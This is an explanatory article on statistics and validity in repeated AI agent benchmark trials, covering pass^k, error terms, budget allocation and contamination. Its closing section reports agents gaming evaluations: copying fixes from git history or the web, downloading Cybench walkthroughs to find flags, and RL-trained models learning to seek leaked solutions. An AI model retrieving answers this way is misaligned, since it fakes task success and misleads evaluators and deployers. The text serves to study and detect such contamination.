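# External validity of repeated AI agent evaluations

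## Repeated trials and the claims drawn from them

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools over many steps. It can search a database, edit a file or book a seat, whereas a plain chatbot only replies with text. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with its own condition for success. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run it several times on every task and average the results.

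An average over repeated runs is steadier than the result of any single run. But extra runs do little to establish external validity, which is whether the result holds for tasks, users and settings outside the test. If an agent's training data included the test tasks, it will keep passing them. A bug in the grading program will keep producing the same wrong verdict, and repetition won't make the test set-up any more like the place where the agent is used.

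### One trial from start to finish

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and wrote 50 tasks in which an agent helps a customer by chat. One reservation in the database belongs to a user named Chen Jackson: business class, Dallas to Los Angeles on 22 May, back on 26 May. Suppose Jackson wants to fly out a day later, on the cheapest direct flight after noon, and to settle any difference in price on a gift card. (The request is invented; the reservation and the rules are the benchmark's.)

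A task is one problem in the benchmark, with its instructions, environment and condition for success. A trial is one run of the agent on a task. The harness is the software that sets up tasks, runs the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. In this example, it loads the database and opens the chat. A second language model plays Jackson from a written instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent has the text of the airline's policy and thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. The scaffold consists of these prompts and tools, and the control loop that feeds each result back to the model.

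The agent asks for the user ID and the reservation number, as the policy requires, and looks up the booking. The policy forbids changing basic economy flights, and the booking tool does not check the ticket type, so the agent has to confirm that this ticket is not basic economy. It searches the flights for 23 May, lists the new flight and its price, waits for an explicit yes, and calls the tool that updates the reservation. The chat ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Yao and colleagues also cap the agent at 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls.

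A grader is the program, language model or person that decides whether a trial passed. Here, a program compares the final database with the one correct version and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Both checks must succeed. The agent's own account of its work does not affect the result. In its engineering guidance, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise notes that an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. This grader leaves much of the transcript unchecked, the transcript being the full record of inputs, reasoning where available, tool calls, results and final answer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by acting without the customer's confirmation and still pass.

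### The same trial five times

The conversations differ when the same task is run five times. In one run, Jackson gives the reservation number at once. In another, he asks about evening flights first, and the agent loses track of the request and books 24 May. The only source of variation is the wording that the two language models produce. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, so most of the variation probably comes from the customer.

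Everything else stays the same: the customer's instruction, the starting database, how the tools respond, the policy and the correct answer. The configuration is what an evaluator holds fixed across trials, namely the model version, scaffold, tools, budget, permissions, environment and simulated user. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider long dialogues of this kind well suited to measuring consistency because errors can build up from turn to turn.

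Conditions that stay fixed across repeated trials deserve more suspicion than those that vary. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* lists several things that can change an AI's score between evaluations: prompt format, random sampling, disagreement among annotators, the choice of test items, ambiguous scoring rules, and unannounced changes to a model behind its API. Running five trials in one configuration deliberately varies only the random sampling. If the prompt happens to suit the agent, that luck raises the score in all five trials.

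The trials also have to be independent. If the harness fails to restore the database after the first trial, the second begins with Jackson already on the later flight. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes clearing leftover data in its checklist for this reason.

### Two ways to score the runs

The usual summary, pass@1, is the average share of single trials that succeed. Yao and colleagues added pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that k trials of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with c successes in n trials they estimate it as

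$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the number of ways to pick k successful trials, divided by the number of ways to pick any k trials. Here are three tasks with five trials each:

| Task | Successes | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
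| Average | | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

(Squaring B's success rate would give 0.36 for pass^2. That shortcut runs too high on average; counting pairs does not.)

A second agent might also score eight successes out of fifteen, but with 3, 3 and 2 successes on the three tasks. Its pass@1 is the same 0.53, while its pass^2 is 0.23 and its pass^5 is zero. An airline could give the first agent task A and keep it away from task C, but it couldn't safely give the second agent any of the three tasks.

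An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It rises with k, reaching 0.67 at k = 5 for the three tasks in the table. It suits a programmer who can generate five patches and test them all, but not Jackson, who gets only one conversation.

Five trials give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds on task A four times in five would still pass all five trials about a third of the time. Task C is harder to interpret, since five failures could mean that the task is hard, that the agent was unlucky, or that nobody could pass the task. While building the retail half of their benchmark, Yao and colleagues ran every task at least 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked those with zero or low success for ambiguous instructions.

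### Four claims of growing reach

People draw at least four different claims from a score like 0.53.

The narrowest claim is the historical one that this agent passed these runs. It requires correct verdicts but no repeated trials, so the evidence is the transcripts, the final state of the database and some check on the grader. Zhu and colleagues use "outcome validity" to mean that a positive result truly indicates success at the task.

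Repeated trials support the prediction that the agent would pass the same tasks again. They estimate benchmark accuracy, the expected success on the fixed set of tasks, and more trials reduce the run-to-run error in that estimate. The trials no longer support the prediction if the configuration changes, for instance when a developer updates the model without changing its name.

Repeated trials of one task do not measure how well an agent handles similar tasks. A thousand trials of Jackson's request give no information about a customer who wants to cancel half a trip. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a benchmark as a sample from a larger domain, so the ranking of models would have shifted a little if its makers had picked a different 200 coding problems. Generalized accuracy is expected success across that larger domain. Estimating it requires more tasks, a defensible account of where they came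 from, and some assurance that the model has not seen them. The airline tasks are not a random sample. Yao and colleagues wrote them by hand and refined the customer's instructions using runs of a GPT-4 Turbo agent, which they acknowledge may have introduced some bias.

Buyers usually care about the claim that the agent would do the job in the target setting, meaning the tasks, users, configuration and standard of success to which the result is meant to apply. Even a large random sample of tasks does not establish this claim if customers in that setting behave differently from those in the test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that two models had roughly equal pass^5 on the airline tasks, but one was about four times as likely to give way when a customer pushed for an exception to policy. Evidence for the claim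 has to include a comparison of the test configuration with the deployed one and, eventually, results from actual use.

### Internal, external and construct validity

The terms for sorting these gaps come from educational research. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) defined internal validity as whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect can be generalized to. They regarded internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret any experiment, and thought the question of external validity could never be completely answered.

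Cook and Campbell added construct validity to the scheme in their 1979 revision. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, apply it to inferences from the particulars of a study to the general concepts they represent. In the airline case, that means inferring "customer-service ability" from 50 simulated chats. The fourth type in their typology, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together, and it is the only type that extra trials directly strengthen. Shadish and colleagues also insist that validity is a property of inferences, never of designs, so no one can judge whether τ-bench is valid until someone states what they want to conclude from it.

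A single agent's score fits this scheme only loosely because there is no treatment. Kirgis and colleagues adapt the scheme so that internal validity covers the step from score to capability, and external validity covers the step from capability to real-world usefulness. Under the 2002 definitions, much of the first step would count as construct validity. The adapted definitions are still more convenient for agents because they follow the order in which people reason from a score.

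Contamination and bad graders are, strictly, faults of internal validity, so one could argue that neither belongs in a discussion of external validity. Contamination means either that the model's training data included tasks or their solutions, or that the agent finds a solution during a trial in a way the target setting would not allow. Campbell and Stanley listed a rough precursor of each fault among the threats to internal validity: "testing", the effect of one test on the score of a second, and "instrumentation", a change in the measuring instrument or the scorers.

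Memorized answers and lenient grading affect external validity because people apply the score to a new setting where these faults no longer raise it. Memorized answers don't help with tasks the model has not seen, and a lenient grader's pass doesn't help a passenger who reaches the gate with the wrong ticket. Repeating the trials reveals neither fault and can make the results look better than they are. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the comparison of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, which is perfectly reliable. An agent that has memorized an answer will tend to pass all five of five trials, which pass^k counts as reliability. An agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, according to Zhu and colleagues, and because it never changes the database, its pass^5 should also be 38%.

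### When the same fault changes sides

Whether a fault is internal or external can depend on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token budget, a cap on how much text a model may process before the harness stops it. Suppose a tight budget cuts agents off halfway through a cyberattack exercise. If the benchmark is meant to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, the low score partly reflects the cap, and the fault is internal. If the benchmark is meant to measure one model with one scaffold and exactly that budget, the score is correct, but applying it to an attacker with more money is an external fault. The effect of the budget can be large. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which cyber agents kept improving, roughly with the logarithm of the tokens they used, over several orders of magnitude.

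The same applies to the 30-action cap on Jackson's chat. An evaluator who finds agents hitting the cap needs to settle what the score is for before deciding whether to raise the cap or only report it.

### Writing down the target setting

That decision should be written down before the first trial. One page is enough, and the people who will deploy the agent should supply most of the content. Kirgis and colleagues, writing about safety evaluation, argue that deployers know best which risks matter and what tolerances are acceptable. The right-hand column below gives an invented airline's answers.

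| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and frequencies | Kinds of request and the share of each | Date changes 80%, several changes at once 15%, disputed refunds 5% |
| Users | Who they are and how they behave | Paying customers, English and Spanish, some angry, some angling for exceptions |
| Tools | Systems the agent can reach, and their defects | Live booking system with occasional time-outs |
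| Permissions | What it may do alone | Flight changes after a yes; staff approve all refunds |
| Budget | Actions, tokens, time, attempts | 40 actions, one attempt per customer |
| Standard of success | Everything that must be true at the end | Right booking, right price quoted, policy kept |
| Cost of errors | Price of each kind of mistake | Wrong flight $400; needless transfer to staff $8 |

The frequencies alone can overturn a score. Let tasks A, B and C from the earlier table stand for the airline's three kinds of request, in that order. Plain pass@1 weights them equally and gives 0.53. Weighted by how often customers ask, expected success is 0.89. Swap the shares of date changes and disputed refunds and it drops to 0.14, with the same agent and the same fifteen runs. (A real estimate would need many tasks of each kind.)

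The last row determines how good a score has to be. Campbell and Stanley describe a school principal choosing between an old textbook and a revised one. The principal can err by keeping the old book when the new one is better, or by adopting the new one when it is no better. The two mistakes do different amounts of harm and affect different people. An airline deciding whether to let an agent change bookings faces the same kind of choice. If a wrong flight costs $400 and a needless transfer costs $8, the airline should accept many needless transfers to avoid one wrong flight.

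## What more repetitions reduce and what they leave

A score can miss the success rate an agent would have in real use because the test is off in one direction, because the benchmark's tasks are easier or harder than usual, or because the agent had a lucky run. These errors add up:

$$\text{score} = \text{true success in the target setting} + \text{systematic error} + \text{task-sampling error} + \text{run-to-run noise}$$

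Take the invented airline again, and suppose its agent would handle 50% of real requests correctly. The simulated customers are more patient than real ones and the grader misses some mistakes, so the agent would average 60% over all the tasks that could have come from the same source. The systematic error is 10 points. The 50 tasks that ended up in the benchmark are a little easy, and with unlimited trials the agent would average 65% on them, which adds 5 points of task-sampling error. The evaluator runs each task once, the agent is slightly unlucky, and the score is 62%:

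$$62 = 50 + 10 + 5 - 3$$

The evaluator sees only the score of 62. Running the same tasks again shrinks the error of 3, and adding tasks shrinks both the 3 and the 5. Neither changes the error of 10, which can come from contamination, wrong verdicts or differences between the test and the job. More testing also doesn't reduce some errors made by language-model judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls running more items "futile" against one of them.

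### Two standard errors

A standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate it for language models by treating the questions as independent draws and splitting each score into that question's average and a random part.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent passes task $i$. One trial gives a 1 or a 0, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging $K$ independent trials divides that variance by $K$, and averaging over $n$ tasks gives

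$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K} = \frac{W}{nK}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}}$$

where $W$, the within-task variance, is the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$. It is zero if every task always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if every task is a coin flip. This is the standard error for benchmark accuracy. The tasks are fixed, so the choice of tasks adds nothing.

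Generalized accuracy needs another term, because a different set of $n$ tasks from the same source would have a different average difficulty. Let $B$, the between-task variance, be the variance of $p_i$ across all the tasks in that source. The average of $n$ independently drawn tasks has variance $B/n$, and the run-to-run part comes on top:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

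Since $K$ divides only $W$, no number of trials can push this error below $\sqrt{B/n}$.

Both errors can be calculated for the three tasks in the earlier table, which had success rates of 1, 0.6 and 0 over five trials each. Only the middle task's results varied between trials. Its contribution to $W$ is 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.30 (the 5/4 corrects for having only five trials), so $W$ averages 0.10 over the three tasks, and the error in benchmark accuracy is √(0.10/15), or 8 points. The error in generalized accuracy can be calculated more simply by dividing the standard deviation of the three success rates, 0.50, by √3, which gives 29 points. The score of 0.53 is therefore a fair estimate of accuracy on these three tasks but a very poor estimate of accuracy on similar ones.

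Treating the fifteen trials as fifteen independent results gives 13 points, which is wrong in both cases. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. Pooling the runs gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

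The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends naming the quantity to be estimated before calculating anything. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on three sets of questions. The tests did not involve agents, but the same statistical methods apply to agent evaluations. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

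Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that estimate each language model's ability together with each question's difficulty, treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Because these regressions use the results of all 22 language models to estimate each question's difficulty, their intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages. They also require extra assumptions about the data, which the evaluator has to check.

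The method also separates $B$ from $W$. For pass/fail results the two sum to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average success rate, so a score determines their total but not how it is split. NIST compares two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, results were fairly consistent for each question and differed more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, results were less consistent for each question and differed less between questions, so extra trials would help more there.

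### Fifty tasks, run again and again

Suppose an agent averages 60% on a benchmark of 50 tasks, with $B$ = 0.1225 and $W$ = 0.1175. This $B$ means that success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points. The systematic error is 10 points, as in the airline case. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Trials per task | Error in benchmark accuracy | Error in generalized accuracy | Systematic error |
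|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.9 | 10 |

Running 25 trials instead of one costs 25 times as much. It reduces the error in benchmark accuracy by four fifths but the error in generalized accuracy by only slightly more than a quarter, and most of that smaller reduction is achieved by the fifth trial.

Narrower intervals can even mislead. If the evaluator reports a 95% interval for generalized accuracy, the interval will contain the agent's true accuracy of 50% about 70% of the time with one trial per task, but only 49% of the time with 25 trials, because it narrows around the wrong value.

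### Five hundred runs, three ways

The evaluator can usually choose how to divide a budget between tasks and trials. With the same $B$ and $W$, 500 runs could go as follows:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Error in generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 25 | 8.0 |

The error in benchmark accuracy is 1.5 points in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs. But each row has a different benchmark, and precisely measuring performance on 20 particular tasks is rarely worth 500 runs.

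*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared such plans on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a planned allocation at the same cost. Once the planned allocation had no new questions left, further runs used different prompt wordings, and the error kept falling.

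Adding tasks doesn't remove systematic error either. With 500 tasks run once each, the 95% interval would contain the airline's true rate of 50% about one time in 200.

These calculations assume that the trials of a task are independent, the configuration stays fixed, every task counts equally, and the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Many coding benchmarks take several tasks from one repository, and an agent that misunderstands the repository may fail them all. If the 50 tasks come in ten families of five, and the success rates of tasks in the same family have a correlation of 0.3, the error in generalized accuracy with 25 trials is 7.4 points instead of 5.0. Resampling whole families rather than single tasks gives an interval that better reflects this correlation.

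If the tasks are not a random sample, the formula for generalized accuracy describes a hypothetical population. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own problems, which were the most recent ones on the site, so they also report the fixed-benchmark error.

### How noisy agents are

The $W$ in the worked example is realistic for coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for 60,000 trials in all. The standard deviation of a full 500-task score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The formula also gives 1.5 points for $W$ = 0.1175 and 500 tasks.

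The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. A team that ran its agent once could have reported any of the ten scores, so a claimed improvement of two or three points may be luck.

Temperature 0 did not remove the variation. In theory, it makes a model always choose its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), but rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduce small differences. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

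Researchers often express the split between $B$ and $W$ as an intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

It is 1 when every task always passes or always fails, and 0 when all tasks are equally hard for the agent. In the worked example it is 0.51.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran 64 trials per question on two benchmarks. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, which require reasoning, browsing and other tools, and a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, whose answers are spread over several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, depending on the difficulty level and the model, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers did not check whether its grading was consistent, so some of the measured noise may come from the grading.

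A higher ICC doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is more consistent, although they treat it as a sign that it is. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30 and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. These figures imply a $W$ of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run in absolute terms. GPT-4o had little room to vary because it failed nearly every question, and its ICC was low because the questions were almost uniformly too hard for it. To measure consistency, it is better to report $W$ itself or pass^k.

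Their advice to run at least 32 trials per question for complex tasks also needs correcting. They found that the ICC drifts downward as trials accumulate, but most of the drift seems to come from their estimator. They calculate $B$ as the variance of the observed task averages, which includes leftover noise of $W/K$. For GPT-5 on GAIA's easiest level, the ICC was 0.797 with two trials and 0.774 with 64, and adding $W/2$ to the 64-trial value of $B$ reproduces the 0.797 almost exactly. Zhou and colleagues subtract $W/K$ first, and found that two or three runs were enough for a usable estimate on their problems.

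Repetition can narrow an interval for generalized accuracy more when $W$ is larger relative to $B$. Unlimited trials divide the variance by at most $1 + W/B$. This factor is 1.96 in the worked example, so the interval can shrink by at most 29%. Zhou and colleagues measured a median factor of 1.34 across models, which allows a 14% reduction, and a maximum of 1.71, which allows 23%. On about 80% of their problems, all five runs passed or all five failed, leaving little noise to average out. They tested models that wrote one program in one reply at a low temperature, so agents that act over many steps may well benefit more from repetition.

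In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and ran each of 432 configurations five times on every task. They report that about 54% of the variance in scores was run-to-run noise, based on three of the tasks and only runs that made a genuine attempt. Over all completed runs, it was about 61%. The 54% isn't comparable with the figures above, because differences between tasks were taken out and the other 46% is variance between configurations.

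Even with five runs, the 95% interval for a typical configuration on the redshift task extended in each direction by 92% of the distance between a trivial score and the reference score. But when the agents received a full recipe for that task, every completed run matched the reference score. An estimate of $W$ therefore applies only to the configuration it came from, and evaluators should measure $W$ again after changing the prompt or the scaffold.

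### Why pass^k is not pass@1 to the power k

An agent's chance of passing a task five times in a row (pass^5) depends on how its failures are spread across tasks, as well as on its pass@1. If its pass@1 is 60% and every task is equally hard, its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If it instead always passes six tasks in ten and always fails the other four, its pass^5 is 60%.

The reason is the order of the operations. pass^k raises each task's success probability to the power $k$ and then averages, whereas the shortcut averages first. For $k$ = 2 the gap between the two is exactly the between-task variance:

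$$\text{pass}^2 = \mu^2 + B$$

In the worked example, that makes 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48.

Real agents fall between the extremes. Devstral-2, a coding model, had a pass@1 of 63.5% in one of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The shortcut gives a pass^5 of 10%, but the measured value was 49.1%. A buyer who relied on the shortcut would have thought the agent far less dependable than it was. The measured value can also mislead, because tasks that always pass or always fail because they are broken widen the gap between the two figures.

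Estimating pass^k takes at least $k$ trials of each task, and preferably many more. If an agent passes a task 90% of the time, its true chance of passing five times in a row is 0.59. Five trials can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, with a standard error of 0.49. With 25 trials, the standard error falls to 0.20.

### When repetition is worth its cost

A few repeated trials are nearly always worth having, because one run per task cannot separate $W$ from $B$. They needn't cover every task. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for 880 coding tasks that runs each task once and a random 220 a second time. The evaluator averages scores within each task and then across tasks, so the repeated tasks don't count double.

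Comparing two systems with similar performance on the same benchmark takes more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level they observed, two full benchmark runs per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, put the cost of one run of SWE-bench Verified at $225 for GPT-5.2 Codex. At that price, nine runs for each of two agents cost about $4,000, and 36 runs each cost about $16,000.

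Those run counts support a claim about the 500 tasks only. To claim that one agent is better on similar tasks, the evaluator has to allow for the choice of tasks as well. If both agents attempt the same tasks, the difficulty they share cancels out, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D + (W_1 + W_2)/K}{n}}$$

where $D$ is the variance, across tasks, of the gap between the two agents' success probabilities. Suppose $D$ is 0.02. On 500 tasks, unlimited trials bring the error down to 0.6 points, and a 2-point lead stands out clearly. On 50 tasks the error never falls below 2.0 points, so no amount of repetition can settle the matter. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbours on their leaderboard in this paired way and could not separate 12 of 15 pairs, even with five runs per problem.

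The number of tasks needed to decide between agents also varies by benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results using only some of the tasks. When any lead counted as a difference between agents, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld and 25% on τ-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

Repetition also pays when new tasks are expensive. If writing and checking a task costs $c_t$ and one trial costs $c_r$, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of trials per task for generalized accuracy is

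$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{W\,c_t}{B\,c_r}}$$

Suppose a task costs $45, a trial costs $0.45, and the budget is $4,500. With the $B$ and $W$ of the worked example, the best number of trials per task is about ten. With one trial per task, the budget covers 99 tasks and the error is 4.9 points. With five, it covers 95 tasks and the error falls to 3.9. Ten trials lower the error by less than another tenth of a point, and with 25 it rises to 4.0. An evaluator who can't estimate the costs precisely will lose little by choosing five.

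On a fixed benchmark, extra trials help most on tasks whose results vary. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) first runs a small pilot on every task, then allocates the remaining trials by a rule chosen beforehand. Ideally, each task gets trials in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. If half the tasks succeed 50% of the time and the other half never vary, this halves the variance of the score compared with spreading the trials evenly. In the pilot, a variable task will sometimes look stable, so the real gain is smaller.

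Rare failures take many more trials to detect. If an agent books the wrong flight in 1% of trials, five trials have only a 5% chance of showing the error, and the evaluator needs about 300 for a 95% chance. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) gives each scenario an impact score and argues for running more trials where a failure would do the most harm, rather than repeating every scenario equally. For the airline, booking changes would get more trials than questions about baggage.

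When $m$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as roughly $3/m$, at 95% confidence. After 500 trials without a failure, this limit is 0.6%. If each wrong flight costs the airline $400, failures could still cost it up to $2.40 per customer on average. The limit applies only to the mix of requests in those trials.

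## Checking for contaminated tasks

Contamination could account for some of the 10-point systematic error in the airline example. Answers to the tasks can reach the agent through the model's training data (training contamination) or during a trial (run-time contamination). Most checks detect only one, so an evaluator who finds no sign of memorized answers still has to check what the agent could look up during a trial.

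### How answers get into training data

Benchmark makers often build tasks from problems that people have already solved, because the known solution makes grading easier. Each task in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 GitHub issues described earlier, gives the agent a bug report and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check the agent's patch. But the original repair is public, and many AI developers train their models on open-source code. A model's training data may therefore include the repaired file, the release notes and the related discussion.

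OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how contamination came to light when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have been introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and it was in fact introduced in 4.1. A line from the release notes was enough for this, so the model didn't need to have memorized the patch.

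Filtering training data only partly prevents contamination. Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into their files so that developers can find and discard every document containing it. OpenAI recommends using canaries strictly and password-protecting published datasets. Both measures protect material that the benchmark's makers wrote, but the original fix on GitHub and the release notes contain no canary, so searching for the string doesn't find them.

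Developers are cautious about how well their filtering works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and adds that contamination may have inflated the score. Students sat the competition in February 2025, and the model's public training data ran to May of that year.

### Why a remembered answer looks reliable

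Suppose an agent remembers the answers to 30% of a benchmark's tasks and passes those 95% of the time. It passes the rest 55% of the time, and would do no better on the remembered tasks if it had never seen them. Its score is

$$0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.55 = 0.67$$

so memory adds 12 points, however many trials the evaluator runs.

Measures of consistency suffer more than the average does. If all tasks within each group are equally hard, the figures are:

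| Tasks | Share | pass@1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | 30% | 95% | 77% |
| Not remembered | 70% | 55% | 5% |
| Whole benchmark | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Memorization raises pass^5 from 5% to 27%, and memorized tasks account for almost nine tenths of that 27%. A buyer who wants to deploy the agent only on tasks it passes every time would mostly be selecting tasks it had memorized.

An agent that passes every trial may have memorized the task, or the task may just be easy. Passing every trial is more suspicious when the task is nearly impossible to solve from the material supplied. A broken task with an unstated requirement, like the one that needs `edit_only`, can therefore help detect contamination. An agent might pass once by guessing the name, but five passes in five trials are worth investigating.

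### Answers the agent finds during a trial

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, built a language-model tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people checked each case of successful cheating it reported. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges from past hacking competitions in which the agent must recover a secret string called a flag. Contestants and organizers often publish walkthroughs after these competitions. GPT-5 used an online walkthrough or flag to solve a challenge in three instances, and o3 did so in one. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for the letters that begin the flags, and submitted the string it found.

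CAISI left internet access on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks required. In two of the 498 tasks, each run once per model, o3 read a newer version of the code and used it. Claude Opus 4 opened some later changes in a repository's history, but CAISI found no case where it opened the actual fix. Answers can also leak without a network. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within their reach.

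CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and the models did not all have the same number of trials on Cybench. The counts are best read as minimums for those models in that set-up.

Later audits found far higher rates on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI designed as a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its 731 public tasks come from real repositories that use git, a program that records every change as a "commit". Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the harness restores the project to a commit before the repair, but the git history still contains traces of later changes unless someone removes them. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the solution from this history in more than 12% of the trials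 it reviewed.

Agents took answers from the public web more often than from the git history. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a language model audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without telling the auditor which trials had passed. In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the accepted repair or the repaired file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the repair from the git history. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of the trials that passed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision by researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports that a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, nearly half the benchmark.

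These rates do not carry over from one configuration to another, so an evaluator has to measure them again for each agent and prompt. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on their revised tasks, the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 trials. Jain found that attempts became more common when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping.

Training can also teach an agent to look for leaks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewarded for passing coding tasks tended to do so by looking at the fixes, which were still in the repositories. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same behavior in both training and evaluation. Its agents also copied working code from a leftover build folder and a second copy of the source, so deleting the git history alone would not have stopped them.

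BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that the agent answers by searching the web, so evaluators cannot turn off its network access. In March 2026 Anthropic re-examined its results with an improved detection method. For a configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 in which several agents work together, it flagged 11 questions with unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 questions. The model still answered five correctly on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. As far as Anthropic's detection could tell, contamination changed both scores only slightly.

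### Recall probes

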